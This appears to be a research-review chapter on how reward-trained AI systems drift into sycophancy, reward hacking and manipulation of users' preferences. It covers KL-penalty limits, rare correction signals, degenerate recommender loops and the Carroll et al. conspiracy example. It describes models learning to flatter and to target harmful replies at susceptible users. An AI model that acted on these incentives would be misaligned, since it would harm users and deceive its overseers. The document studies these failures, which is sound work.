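Even a reward measured without error can cause harm if it omits something people value. Suppose the value of a news feed is the sum of its advertising revenue, quality of engagement, variety and community well-being. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four cannot add up to more than 100. The operator rewards only revenue and engagement quality, because the other two are hard to measure.

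Suppose the feed starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 units each of variety and well-being, for a total value of 16. Optimisation shifts resources to revenue and engagement quality, the two rewarded quantities. The total reaches its maximum of 20 when all four quantities equal 5. But the reward is only 10 at that point and can still grow, so the shift continues until revenue and engagement quality reach 7.1 each and variety and well-being reach zero. The reward and the total are then both 14.1, which leaves the total below its starting value of 16.

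The four quantities and the limit come from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), which proves a general result. The paper assumes that people value every attribute, that more of any attribute uses up shared resources, that the reward depends on only some attributes, and that optimisation runs to completion. If the process settles down, every attribute the reward omits ends at its minimum. This is because the system can score higher by reducing an omitted attribute and spending the freed resources on a rewarded one, until the omitted attribute can go no lower.

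Optimising any incomplete reward eventually pushes the total value below any chosen level if two further conditions hold. Moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If the omitted attributes cannot fall very low, the same reward can be beneficial. For example, if a rule kept variety and well-being at 4 or more, the feed would end at a total value of 19.7, well above its starting value.

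The result also fails if the system leaves omitted attributes unchanged, or if people revise the reward often enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that revising the reward to target whatever people currently care about most brings steady improvement, provided the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the revisions. User feedback also rarely omits an attribute completely. For example, accurate answers earn some thumbs-up ratings when users can check them, which gives accuracy some protection that the paper's model doesn't include.

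Scoring several qualities separately can help. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) compared replies along three learned dimensions and rescaled each so that none could dominate. After adjustment for length, an AI judge preferred their model's replies to a fixed competitor's 56.5% of the time, compared with 41.9% for a model trained in the ordinary way with a single score. The three dimensions can still miss other qualities.

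Including too much in the reward is also risky. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for a step towards a goal can keep a system at that step indefinitely. For example, a language app that gets a small reward for each lesson and a large one for fluency may get the most reward overall by never letting the student become fluent.

### Would a stronger KL penalty solve the problem?

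Raising β limits how much more sycophantic the policy can become by keeping it close to its starting point, but it restricts useful changes too. Limiting flattery to 31% in the earlier example requires a β of about 10.6. At that β, a useful trait that also starts at 30%, with a reward gap twice as large, would rise only to 32%. No finite β brings flattery below 30%, because the penalty changes the size of the shift but not its direction.

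Experiments show the same trade-off. Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without a penalty, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that, in training on mathematics, a larger penalty delayed a collapse but substantially lowered accuracy.

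KL divergence is also a poor measure of how much a particular habit has changed. Raising the share of flattering replies from 30% to 100% can produce a divergence of as little as log(1/0.3), or about 1.2, if the relative frequencies of the flattering replies stay the same. Picking the best of 1,000 replies produces a divergence of about 5.9. A limit that allows a moderate amount of useful training is therefore loose enough to let one common trait spread to every reply.

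*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can be enough if the reward model's errors are independent of true quality and extreme errors are sufficiently rare ("light-tailed"). In that case, relaxing the penalty can raise true quality without limit. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can get an enormous reward while staying close to the reference policy and not improving true quality. For example, suppose a flaw in the reward model gives 10,000 points to a string that the reference policy writes once in a billion replies. A policy that writes it once in a thousand replies raises its average reward by 10 points, at a KL divergence of only 0.013.

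Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found no clear sign of heavy tails, so this failure may be uncommon. They acknowledge that the independence condition is harder to meet. A rater's preference for agreement is an error that depends on what the reply says, and it is largest when the user is wrong.

A different penalty may work better than the usual KL penalty. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) prove that if a reward correlates with the true objective under the reference policy, a suitable penalty guarantees a lower bound on the true improvement. Their penalty uses the chi-squared divergence, which grows faster than KL when something rare becomes common. It also compares the situations a policy brings about, while the usual KL penalty compares only the policy's choices in each situation. In four test settings, including language-model training, their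 penalty prevented reward hacking better than the usual one. The penalty has to be stronger when the correlation is weaker. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the strength as proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation. An operator who cannot measure the true objective has to guess r.

Such a penalty limits drift only from its reference policy, and a system that learns from users often replaces that policy. If each round of training starts from the last deployed version and measures divergence from it, the shifts compound. With the reward gap fixed at 0.5, ten rounds at β = 1 multiply the odds of flattery by exp(5), the same as one round at β = 0.1. Flattery rises from 30% to 98%, although no single round adds more than about 12 percentage points.

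## Why can a system settle on a harmful policy when correction is rare?

Training can end at a harmful policy for two reasons. The reward may be wrong, so that the harmful policy scores highest. Or a better but very different policy may score higher, but training never reaches it because no small change to the harmful policy raises the score. In that case the harmful policy is a local optimum.

A policy stuck in a local optimum needs a different fix from one trained on a wrong reward. Wider exploration can move a policy out of a local optimum, but under a wrong reward it only helps training find the harmful policy sooner. Both failures stem partly from a shortage of corrective signal, meaning feedback that lowers the reward for behaviour that pleases users now but causes harm later.

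### How much harm has to reach the data?

Suppose an assistant can either flatter a user or reply plainly. In this invented example, flattery raises the immediate rating by 0.06 on average. In 5% of cases it also leads to harm, such as a quarrel the user would otherwise have settled, and each harm counts as −10 on the same scale. The true average effect of flattery is therefore 0.06 − 0.05 × 10 = −0.44.

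The training data contain only the harms that someone reports and that the operator can trace to a reply. If a share c of harms reaches the data at full weight, then:

learned advantage of flattery = 0.06 − 0.5c

This is positive whenever c is below 12%. In general, the threshold is the immediate gain divided by the product of the probability and severity of harm. The table shows where training would end if 30% of replies were flattering at the start and the KL penalty strength β were 0.05.

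| Harms that reach the data | Learned advantage | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 59% |
| 5% | 0.035 | 46% |
| 12% | 0 | 30% |
| 20% | −0.04 | 16% |
| All | −0.44 | under 0.01% |

More feedback of the same kind would make the estimate of the learned advantage more precise without changing c.

The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that each report reflects the full severity of the harm. A thumbs-down records that something went wrong but not how badly. If labels run from 0 to 1, a report can lower a label by at most 1. Even if users reported every harm and each report had this maximum effect, flattery would keep a learned advantage of 0.06 − 0.05 = 0.01. Small batches add noise. When a fifth of harms reach the data, one flattering reply in a hundred brings a report, so a batch of 100 flattering replies has a 37% chance of containing no reports.

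There are several reasons to expect c to be low. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that users may rate a reply before its bad effects appear, and that they don't see everything an assistant does. In one of their simulated tasks, the assistant books travel with a tool whose output the user can't see, so the user can't tell at the time whether a booking went through. Operators can also lose negative signal, as Cursor did when it discarded broken tool calls from its training data. Some of the harm also falls on people who never rate anything, such as the friend who doesn't get an apology.

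A high average c may not protect everyone, because a policy can treat users differently. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, models learned to aim harmful replies at the 2% of users who rewarded them.

### When a better policy lies across a valley

Now suppose that the feedback counts every harm in full, and that candid replies earn more than flattering ones. Training can still end with flattery. In another invented example, each chat has two replies, and each reply is candid with probability x, independently of the other. Users give the chat 0.8 if both replies are candid and 0.6 if both are flattering. They give it only 0.2 if it mixes the two, because an assistant that praises a plan and then criticises it seems unreliable. The average reward is:

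0.8x² + 0.2 × 2x(1 − x) + 0.6(1 − x)² = 0.6 − 0.8x + x²

The slope of this curve is 2x − 0.8, which is negative until x reaches 0.4. Training that follows the slope from any starting point below 0.4 ends at x = 0, with a reward of 0.6. From any point above 0.4 it ends at x = 1, with a reward of 0.8.

Cautious A/B tests would not reveal the mistake. A version with 10% candid replies scores 0.53 and one with 50% scores 0.45, both lower than an assistant that always flatters. A new version wins only if more than 80% of its replies are candid, and few operators would make such a large change after seeing smaller ones fail.

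The trap exists because the value of a candid reply depends on how often the assistant is candid elsewhere. If each kind of reply earned a fixed reward, policy gradient, a standard training method, would eventually converge on the best one, provided it could adjust each option's probability separately and had the exact average rewards. But this might take extremely long. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) illustrates the delay with three options worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The policy starts by choosing them 1%, 5% and 94% of the time, for an average reward of 0.149. The first two options are well above that average, so training makes both more likely.

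Policy gradient adjusts each option's score in proportion to the option's probability times its advantage over the average. In this example, the best option has a probability of 0.01 and an advantage of 0.851, for a product of about 0.009. The second-best has a probability of 0.05 and an advantage of 0.751, for a product of about 0.038. The second-best option's score therefore rises more than four times as fast, and it soon dominates, leaving the best option too rare to catch up quickly. The policy needed more than 7,000 steps to move past the second-best option, so an operator who stopped after 1,000 could easily mistake the delay for a permanent limit.

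Mei and Osband propose giving more weight to rare choices that turn out well, and their method escapes much faster. But they also construct a case in which it gets stuck because different situations share the same parameters. Language models share parameters across all their replies, so the guarantee for separately adjustable options does not cover them. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (2025) proves that sharing parameters can create many local optima even when rewards are fixed. The result is for simple policies that score each option from a list of its features and are trained on logged data. In some problems, the number of local optima grows exponentially with the number of options.

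However, a language model can read its first reply before it writes the second. If it learned to be candid in the second whenever it had been candid in the first, it could move from flattering in both replies to being candid in both without producing many mixed chats. The two-reply example is therefore best read as a warning about habits that a policy cannot easily coordinate, such as its tone across separate conversations with the same user.

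### Why the current policy's data rarely show the alternative

Users can only rate the replies they receive. An assistant that nearly always flatters therefore collects almost no feedback on candid replies, so its reward model can be wrong about candour for a long time without anyone noticing.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, analyse this problem for a learner that always picks the option that looks best so far. Suppose flattery earns 0.6 and candour would earn 0.8, but a few unlucky early ratings have led the reward model to predict 0.5 for candour. The learner keeps choosing flattery and gets the 0.6 that the model predicts, so its observations agree with the model but never test the faulty prediction. Slivkins and colleagues call such a self-confirming account of the rewards a decoy, and prove that if one exists, the learner has some chance of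 staying stuck on it forever, though that chance may be very small.

The same work also describes when a greedy learner succeeds. If the learner knows that the average rewards for flattery and candour add up to 1.4, it can infer that candour averages 0.8 once it observes that flattery averages 0.6. In some models with a simple linear structure, greedy learning also succeeds when users' situations are diverse enough, probably because different options look best in different situations, so the learner tries most of them. The same learner fails in almost all cases when the only structure is that similar situations have similar rewards.

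A language model is not fully greedy, since it samples its replies and can occasionally produce an unusual one. But if training drew 16 replies per prompt, a reply with a probability of one in 10,000 would turn up for only about one prompt in 625. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested how much the starting probability matters by rewarding models for producing a particular quotation. Models that had no real chance of producing it at the start never did, so they earned no reward. One model with a starting probability of about 3.5% made no progress for 40 steps and then learned the quotation, while a smaller model that started at about 0.5% failed to learn it. Because the two models also differed in size, the starting probability may not explain the whole difference. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) reaches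 a similar conclusion in theory, finding that exploration is efficient only if the starting model already gives enough probability to nearly optimal replies.

The KL penalty makes rare replies even harder to reach. Raising a reply's probability from one in a million to near certainty adds a penalty of about 13.8β, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the penalty rules out any reply to which the reference policy gives zero probability. In the two-reply example, suppose that 10% of the reference policy's replies are candid. An always-candid policy then incurs a penalty of about 4.6β per chat, compared with 0.2β for an always-flattering one. Once β exceeds about 0.045, the candid policy's extra penalty outweighs its extra 0.2 in reward, and flattery becomes the better choice even for a training method that could jump across the valley.

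Some developers therefore periodically replace the reference policy with a recent version of the policy being trained. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the KL term can dominate training until the policy hardly changes, and that resets let it keep improving. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), resets also worked better than a fixed penalty or one that gradually weakened. But resets can also move a policy further towards whatever a faulty reward favours.

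Better feedback may not repair a policy that has already gone wrong. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of training with a large reward model in place of human raters. When each round started from the previous round's policy, a policy over-optimised twice did not recover, even though each round used a new reward model. They attribute this to a loss of variety in its replies. Restarting from the original policy each time was the most reliable approach, but it discarded whatever the policy had learned.

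### Stable under retraining is not the same as optimal

The theory of performative prediction, introduced in 2020, describes feedback loops between a deployed model and the data used to train its successor. It applies whenever a prediction changes the outcome it predicts, as when a traffic app recommends an empty road and drivers fill it.

Let θ be a model's settings and D(θ) the data that appear once people react to that model. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower loss when each is measured on the data it produces itself. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on D(θ), the data the first model has already produced. Retraining treats the latest data as given, so it can settle on a stable model that is far from optimal. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, compare stability to an echo chamber, where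 people find their ideas confirmed without learning whether the ideas hold up elsewhere.

The standard results use four quantities:

- ε measures how far the data move when the model changes by one unit.
- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum.
- s measures how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data change.
- L measures how fast the loss itself changes when the data change.

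Repeated retraining converges to a stable point if ε, which measures how strongly people's reactions depend on the model, is less than γ/s. Every stable point then lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal point, so stable and optimal points are almost the same when ε is close to zero.

The bound can also be useless, as in an example by Miller and colleagues. The model is a single number θ, limited to the range from −1 to 1. Deploying it produces data with the value z = εθ, and the loss is −sθz + γθ²/2. When s = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, the convergence condition holds and each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75. A model that starts at 1 moves to 0.75, then 0.56, and approaches 0. But the loss after people have reacted is −0.25θ², which rises from −0.25 to −0.14, then −0.08, and approaches 0. Every round picks the best model for the latest data, yet the process approaches the worst model in the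 range. The bound only guarantees that the final model is within 1.5 of the best one, which rules nothing out because no model in the range is more than 1 away from 0.

Miller and colleagues built this example to show what can go wrong. With ε below 0.5, the same retraining would end at the best model. Their result still means that an operator can't take the end of drift as evidence of a good policy, because a system whose scores no longer change between rounds may just have reached a stable point.

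A newer result is more encouraging. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, supposes that people's reactions have one part that doesn't depend on the model, such as the quality of a video, and another that grows with the model's own prediction. A site might show videos with a high predicted watch time more prominently, which makes people watch them for longer. If q is the part due to quality and b is the strength of the model's influence, then retraining with a penalty δ on large predictions gives:

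new prediction = (q + b × old prediction) / (1 + δ)

This converges to q/(1 + δ − b) whenever b lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. A large enough penalty δ therefore makes retraining converge even if the model strongly influences people. If b is the same for every video, the final predictions rank the videos by quality.

The ranking can be wrong when b varies. Suppose video A has a quality of 2 and isn't affected by its prediction, while video B has a quality of 1 and b = 0.75. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 2 for A and 4 for B, so the worse video ranks first. With δ = 1 they settle at 1 and 0.8, which restores the right order. (These numbers are invented too.)

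Retraining still preserves the part of people's reactions that doesn't depend on the model. If users like flattery from any assistant, that preference is a stable signal and will survive retraining.

These results concern predictive models, and the guarantees for policies are weaker. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier retraining methods for policies that change their own rewards were designed only to find a stable policy, which is generally not optimal. According to *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026), even reaching a stable policy by repeated optimisation requires strong assumptions that the rewards and the environment respond only weakly to the policy. Without these assumptions, a mixture of successive policies can still reach a weaker, local kind of stability. Retraining may also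 fail to settle. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) studies training on comparisons between a model's own recent replies. If the updates are too aggressive, the policy can oscillate when preferences are circular (A over B, B over C and C over A), and can collapse to an extreme when preferences form a strict ranking.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that retraining the reward model on the policy's latest outputs can strengthen the errors the policy exploits. Standard training treats the current reward model as fixed and does not account for how the policy's replies will change the next one. They derive the missing term, which measures how much producing a reply would lead the next reward model to score the policy's replies higher. In their analysis, an optimiser that included this term would avoid replies that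 the current reward model overrates. In their tests on small neural networks, the failure was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people valued. On-policy data therefore help only as far as the reward model can fit them.

### Will harmed users complain or leave?

Complaints from harmed users correct a harmful policy if enough of them arrive and they carry enough weight, as in the 12% example. When harmed users stop using the product instead, correction is less reliable, because they also stop supplying feedback.

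Suppose an assistant has 100 users. Eighty are happy with it and give it an average rating of 0.9, while the other 20 give it 0.3, so the overall average is 0.78. If the 20 unhappy users leave, the average rises to 0.9 even though nobody is better served. An A/B test that averages ratings over active users would therefore favour a version that drives those 20 away. If the operator counted each departed user as 0, that version's average would be 0.72, below the original 0.78, and the test would favour the version that keeps them.

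Losing a fifth of all users would normally alarm an operator, but new users can hide the loss. If 20 of 100 users leave and 25 people who enjoy flattery join in the same month, the total rises to 105. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) makes the same point about prediction systems, whose overall accuracy can improve as a badly served minority shrinks, because that group counts for less in the average.

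When users leave, the next version can also become worse for the unhappy users who stay. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, simulated a classifier that served two groups. Each group started with 1,000 users and gained 1,000 newcomers per round, and users left at a rate equal to the classifier's error rate for their group. At first the classifier served both groups well. Then, by chance, it made slightly more errors for one group, more of that group's members left, and the retrained classifier fitted the other group better. In most runs, accuracy for the losing group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. Equal treatment was an unstable equilibrium, so a small random imbalance could tip the system towards serving one group at the expense of the other.

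Hashimoto and colleagues also studied autocomplete with 1,000 paid participants, who retyped tweets written in either African-American or Standard American English. The autocomplete models had learned from different mixtures of the two. Participants rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using the system, and the researchers used these answers to simulate how each group would grow or shrink. Simulated retention for the African-American English group was about 0.7 with ordinary training and 0.85 with a method that gave more weight to the examples the model handled worst. No participant actually left a product, so the experiment supports a link between poor service and a stated wish to leave, but the spiral over time was only simulated.

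Harm is most likely to correct itself when users notice it quickly and can tell what caused it. A programmer whose new code crashes within minutes knows which assistant wrote it and can quickly reject the code or switch to a competitor. Even then, this corrects the system only if the operator records the rejection as negative feedback and includes former users in its metrics. But someone whose friendship fades after months of one-sided advice from an assistant may never connect the two, and may rate the assistant highly throughout. The number of users who leave is also an unreliable measure of harm if the system has changed its users so that they no longer object.

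## What happens when the system changes the users it learns from?

A system that learns from feedback can earn more reward by satisfying people's preferences better, or by changing those preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. The second is called induced preference shift, and it may not show up in later ratings.

### How exposure can push interests to extremes

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models one user and a recommender. The user's interest in an item is a number, positive for liking and negative for disliking. An item can also be a whole category, such as football videos. The recommender shows a few items at a time, and in the simulated version the user clicks on each with probability 1/(1 + exp(−interest)), the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. A click then raises the user's interest in the item by a small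 amount δ, and passing over the item lowers it by δ.

A version without chance has an exact solution. Let each showing change the interest μ by kμ + b. After t showings:

μₜ = (μ₀ + b/k)(1 + k)ᵗ − b/k

An interest that starts at exactly −b/k never moves. If k = 0.1 and b = −0.05, this resting point is 0.5. The table shows the chances of a click for two people who start just above and just below it, calculated from their interests with the formula from the simulation.

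| Showings | Ana's interest | Ana clicks | Ben's interest | Ben clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 65% | 0.40 | 60% |
| 20 | 1.17 | 76% | −0.17 | 46% |
| 40 | 5.03 | 99% | −4.03 | 2% |

With the signs reversed, so that k = −0.1 and b = 0.05, the resting point is still 0.5, but each showing moves a person's interest a tenth of the way towards it, and both people settle at a 62% chance of clicking. Interests stay bounded for any k between −2 and 0. For any positive k, they grow without limit unless they start exactly at the resting point. The outcome depends on whether familiarity makes people keener or bores them. In this model, a recommender can change how fast interests grow, but not the sign of k.

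When changes in interests are partly random, Jiang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of degeneracy. Interests are weakly degenerate if they eventually move past any given distance from where they started, even if they return in between. They are strongly degenerate if they eventually stay beyond any given distance.

Both theorems concern an item that the recommender never stops showing. Weak degeneracy is certain if a user's interest can always rise when it is above some level and can always fall when it is below that level, provided the chances of these changes vary smoothly with the level of interest. Strong degeneracy also needs every change in interest to stay within a fixed size and, once interest is extreme enough, the average change to make it more extreme by at least some fixed amount.

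Weak degeneracy can hold even when a user's interest is very unlikely to become extreme in practice. Suppose clicks bore the user, so that each click lowers the interest by 0.01 and each skipped showing raises it by 0.01. The interest keeps returning to the middle, but the first theorem still applies because a long run of outward steps is always possible. Reaching an interest of 3 from the middle would take more than 10¹⁹⁰ showings on average. If clicks raise the interest by 0.01 instead, an interest that starts at 1 typically reaches 3 after about 280 showings. Only the second theorem singles out this second case, which is the only one of the two that should worry an operator.

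### Why better predictions can make it worse

Jiang and colleagues then simulated a pool of 100 items, with five shown at each of 5,000 steps. They compared five ways of choosing the items, listed here from the fastest degeneration to the slowest:

1. The "optimal oracle" has access to δ and shows the items whose interest grows fastest with clicks.
2. The "oracle" has access to the user's current interests and shows the top five.
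3. Thompson sampling estimates click rates from past clicks, draws a plausible rate for each item at random, and shows the items with the highest draws.
4. The upper-confidence-bound method also learns from clicks, but gives a bonus to items it has rarely shown.
5. The random method ignores the user.

Both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to five items under every method except random choice. Accurate prediction speeds this up because it finds items the user already likes. The user clicks on those items and becomes more interested in them, which makes them the best choice again.

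Adding random noise to the oracle's scores might seem an obvious cure, but a little noise made degeneration faster. Without noise, the oracle keeps showing the items that ranked highest at the start. Noise gives other items a chance, including some whose interest grows more quickly, and these then take over. Larger amounts of noise did slow the process. (The simulation drew δ from between −0.01 and 0.01, so about half the items were of the boring kind. The paper states that every interest must diverge, but its second theorem covers only items with a positive δ.)

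The surest remedy is to limit how many times the recommender shows each item, so that no interest can grow forever. The pool of items must then grow at least in proportion to time, since otherwise some item would have to be shown without limit. In simulations of 10,000 steps, Thompson sampling needed this linear growth to stop degenerating. Random choice and the upper-confidence-bound method levelled off even when the pool grew only with the square root of time, though by the same argument such slow growth could only delay degeneration. Both oracles degenerated at every growth rate, because nothing made them show the new items.

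If people are interested in categories rather than individual videos, a video site may not meet the condition even though it gains new videos every minute. Showing users a thousand new football videos would then be like showing them the same item a thousand more times.

People also lose interest for reasons unrelated to the feed. *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems* (Khritankov and Pilkevich, 2021) extended the model to include this. Random noise in the user's interests that averages to zero did not stop the loop, but occasional resets did. If clicks add 0.005 on average and an interest has a 1% chance per step of resetting to a new starting value, its average growth is at most 0.005 × (1/0.01 − 1), or about 0.5. Someone who takes up a new hobby every few months may therefore be fairly safe from a feed that would trap someone with steadier interests.

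### When a reward pays for changing people

In Jiang's model, the drift is a side effect of showing people what they like. Carroll and colleagues ask when a system's reward makes changing people the best strategy. A standard decision process has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Their dynamic-reward version has a separate reward function for each "cognitive state" the person might be in, which includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences. The system's actions can change this cognitive state along with the outside world. The same person may therefore score the same action differently in different cognitive states, and the framework doesn't specify which score should count.

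In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing the content makes Bob a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary self.

| Who judges | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Over ten steps, doing nothing scores 100 points. Showing the content every time loses 100 points at the first step and gains 100 at each of the next nine, for a total of 800. A recommender trained to maximise the sum of Bob's reactions would therefore convert him, although he objects at the start. Over two steps, converting him scores less than doing nothing (0 points against 20), but over three or more it scores higher. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a permanent change between two sets of preferences: if the best long-run average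 reward after the change is higher than any available before it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

Keeping the reward fixed does not solve the problem. Suppose the operator fits a reward model once, when Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, and every piece of conspiracy content scores 100 from then on. If Bob loses interest, the best policy under this reward is to draw him back in, whatever he now wants. This problem, called reward lock-in, may persist even if the operator refits the reward model, because once Bob has been drawn back in, he will ask for more conspiracy content and the new model will score it as highly as the old one did.

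The same numbers also fit Diana, who is tired, scrolling on the sofa, and does not want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercise. Once she is up and energetic, she is glad of the nudges. Many people would want the system to encourage Diana but leave Bob alone, and no rule based only on the rewards and how they change can do both.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight candidate objectives. The third column gives the best policy for Bob over ten steps if he starts as his ordinary self.

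| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Bob | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Convert | Pays for making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Convert | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leave alone | Locks in early preferences |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the system | Leave alone | Gives up on helping people develop better than that, and can still reward some influence |
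| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the system leaves their development unchanged | Leave alone | May permit almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with no planning ahead | Leave alone | Weaker performance, and some influence pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Someone has to choose |
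| ParetoUD | Every version, none of which may end up worse off than without the system | Leave alone | May permit almost nothing |

Diana's case has the same numbers as Bob's, so every objective that leaves Bob unchanged also leaves Diana inactive, except the privileged reward. With that objective, the designer can favour the ordinary Bob and the energetic Diana, but must decide each case by hand. That may be possible for two examples, but hardly for a chatbot that discusses every topic.

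Optimizing for a user's initial reward function has another drawback. In another example, Derek wants above all to be a poet, and an assistant that honours this ambition pushes him into a life he comes to hate. It then keeps him there because it judges his life only by his original preferences.

Existing training methods roughly match some of these objectives. Training a recommender to maximise clicks over a long period resembles optimising real-time reward. Training a chatbot on people's comparisons of replies resembles optimising final reward, because people judge a reply after it has affected them. A reply that persuades or flatters the judge can therefore score well, which is a reason to expect sycophancy from the chatbot even when raters are careful. Both matches rest on simplifying assumptions.

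Using a shorter planning horizon would protect Bob, but it exposes users to other kinds of influence. A recommender that plans only one step ahead will promote clickbait, because it counts the immediate click but not the later loss of trust. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

### Which training methods find the opportunity

A system can have an incentive to change its users without learning to pursue it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it were absent, and revealed if training would lead the learner to pursue it. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that a system causes in its own input data, whether by changing its users' interests or by driving some users away.

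They built small tests to find out which training methods reveal such incentives. In one, a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, playing against its own previous choice. Defecting immediately earns half a point more than cooperating, but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that always defects averages −0.5, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Training counted only the immediate reward, so the learner was supposed to defect. Frequent cooperation would mean that it had started giving up immediate reward to improve its future situation, as a recommender does when it cultivates users who are easy to please.

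Ordinary policy-gradient training almost always led to defection, as intended, but population-based training often did not. This method trains many copies of a learner side by side and at regular intervals replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. It produced more cooperation when the population was large and the intervals were short. Each copy still trained only on immediate reward, but the copies with the highest reward at selection time tended to be those that had cooperated one step earlier. In a related prediction test, the same method taught learners to guess one number badly because this made another number easier to predict in the next round.

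Cooperation also arose without an outer selection loop. Q-learning, a method that estimates the average reward of each action, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards. When a learner usually repeats its last choice, cooperation mostly follows cooperation and earns 0, while defection mostly follows defection and earns −0.5. The learner's estimates mix the effect of the current choice with that of the previous one, so defection no longer gets the higher estimate.

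Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. They assumed that seeing an article increases a user's interest in its topic, and that users return more often when they like the top article, so any training method would cause some change. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also moved users' interests further and changed the mix of users faster. The mix usually collapsed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Population-based training caused more shift than ordinary training only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%. Below that level it caused less, so a test on a weak early version could miss the problem.

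Their proposed fix, context swapping, moves each learner between copies of the environment, so that if one learner gives up reward now for more later, another learner receives the later reward. This brought results in the small tests close to normal but did not work in the news simulation.

Companies often have an outer loop too. A team may train an assistant on immediate ratings and then keep the version that brings the most users back after a month. That selection could favour versions that change users, even though each training run optimises only for ratings of the current reply. The experiments used very simple learners and far more rounds of selection than a company has releases, so they show that this can happen but not how large the effect would be. Hiding the incentive would not prevent every change in users, since a system can alter people's tastes even when doing so doesn't increase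 its reward.

### A field experiment with a temporary boost

Field evidence on this loop is scarce because collecting it requires randomly changing what people see and then following both the people and the recommender. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, did this on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. For about a week from 29 April 2022, the platform promoted short videos in which 28 celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep.

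The platform randomly assigned 10% of users to the treatment. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender added a small bonus to the score of the reminder videos for these users. The bonus stopped once a user had received one reminder, so it affected at most one of the roughly 400 videos an average user gets in a day. Luo and colleagues sampled 100,000 treated and 100,000 untreated users. About 18.5% of the treated users received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the untreated users.

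The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. During that week, the treated group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the control group's, and its total use was 2.18% higher. These averages include the many treated users who never saw a reminder. Among people who saw one only because of the bonus, late-night use rose by an estimated 93%.

After the bonus ended, late-night use stayed higher, by 6.9% in the first week and 3.6% in the eighth. The effect on total use was between 0.8% and 1% for six weeks, often near the limit of statistical significance, and then became too small to detect.

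Luo and colleagues attribute this to what the recommender learned. Before the campaign, it underestimated some users' interest in celebrity content and, like a greedy learner, rarely tested that estimate. The reminders supplied the missing data, and later updates moved the feed towards related content.

The composition of the feed gives some support. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommendations going to games rose by 3.9%, from 3.92% to about 4.07%, and the share going to anime rose by 2.5%, while books fell by 2.4% and cars by 1.8%. Categories gained more if, before the experiment, they had often appeared in the feeds of people who liked celebrity content. Live-stream viewing, which the short-video recommender does not control, did not change, so a general rise in attachment to the platform is a less likely explanation.

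Other evidence fits less well. Celebrity entertainment itself gained only 0.6%, less than games or astrology. If the recommender was correcting an underestimate, the effect should be largest for people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates followed this pattern, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The analysis also treats each user's days as separate observations, which makes small changes in the feed look more certain than they are.

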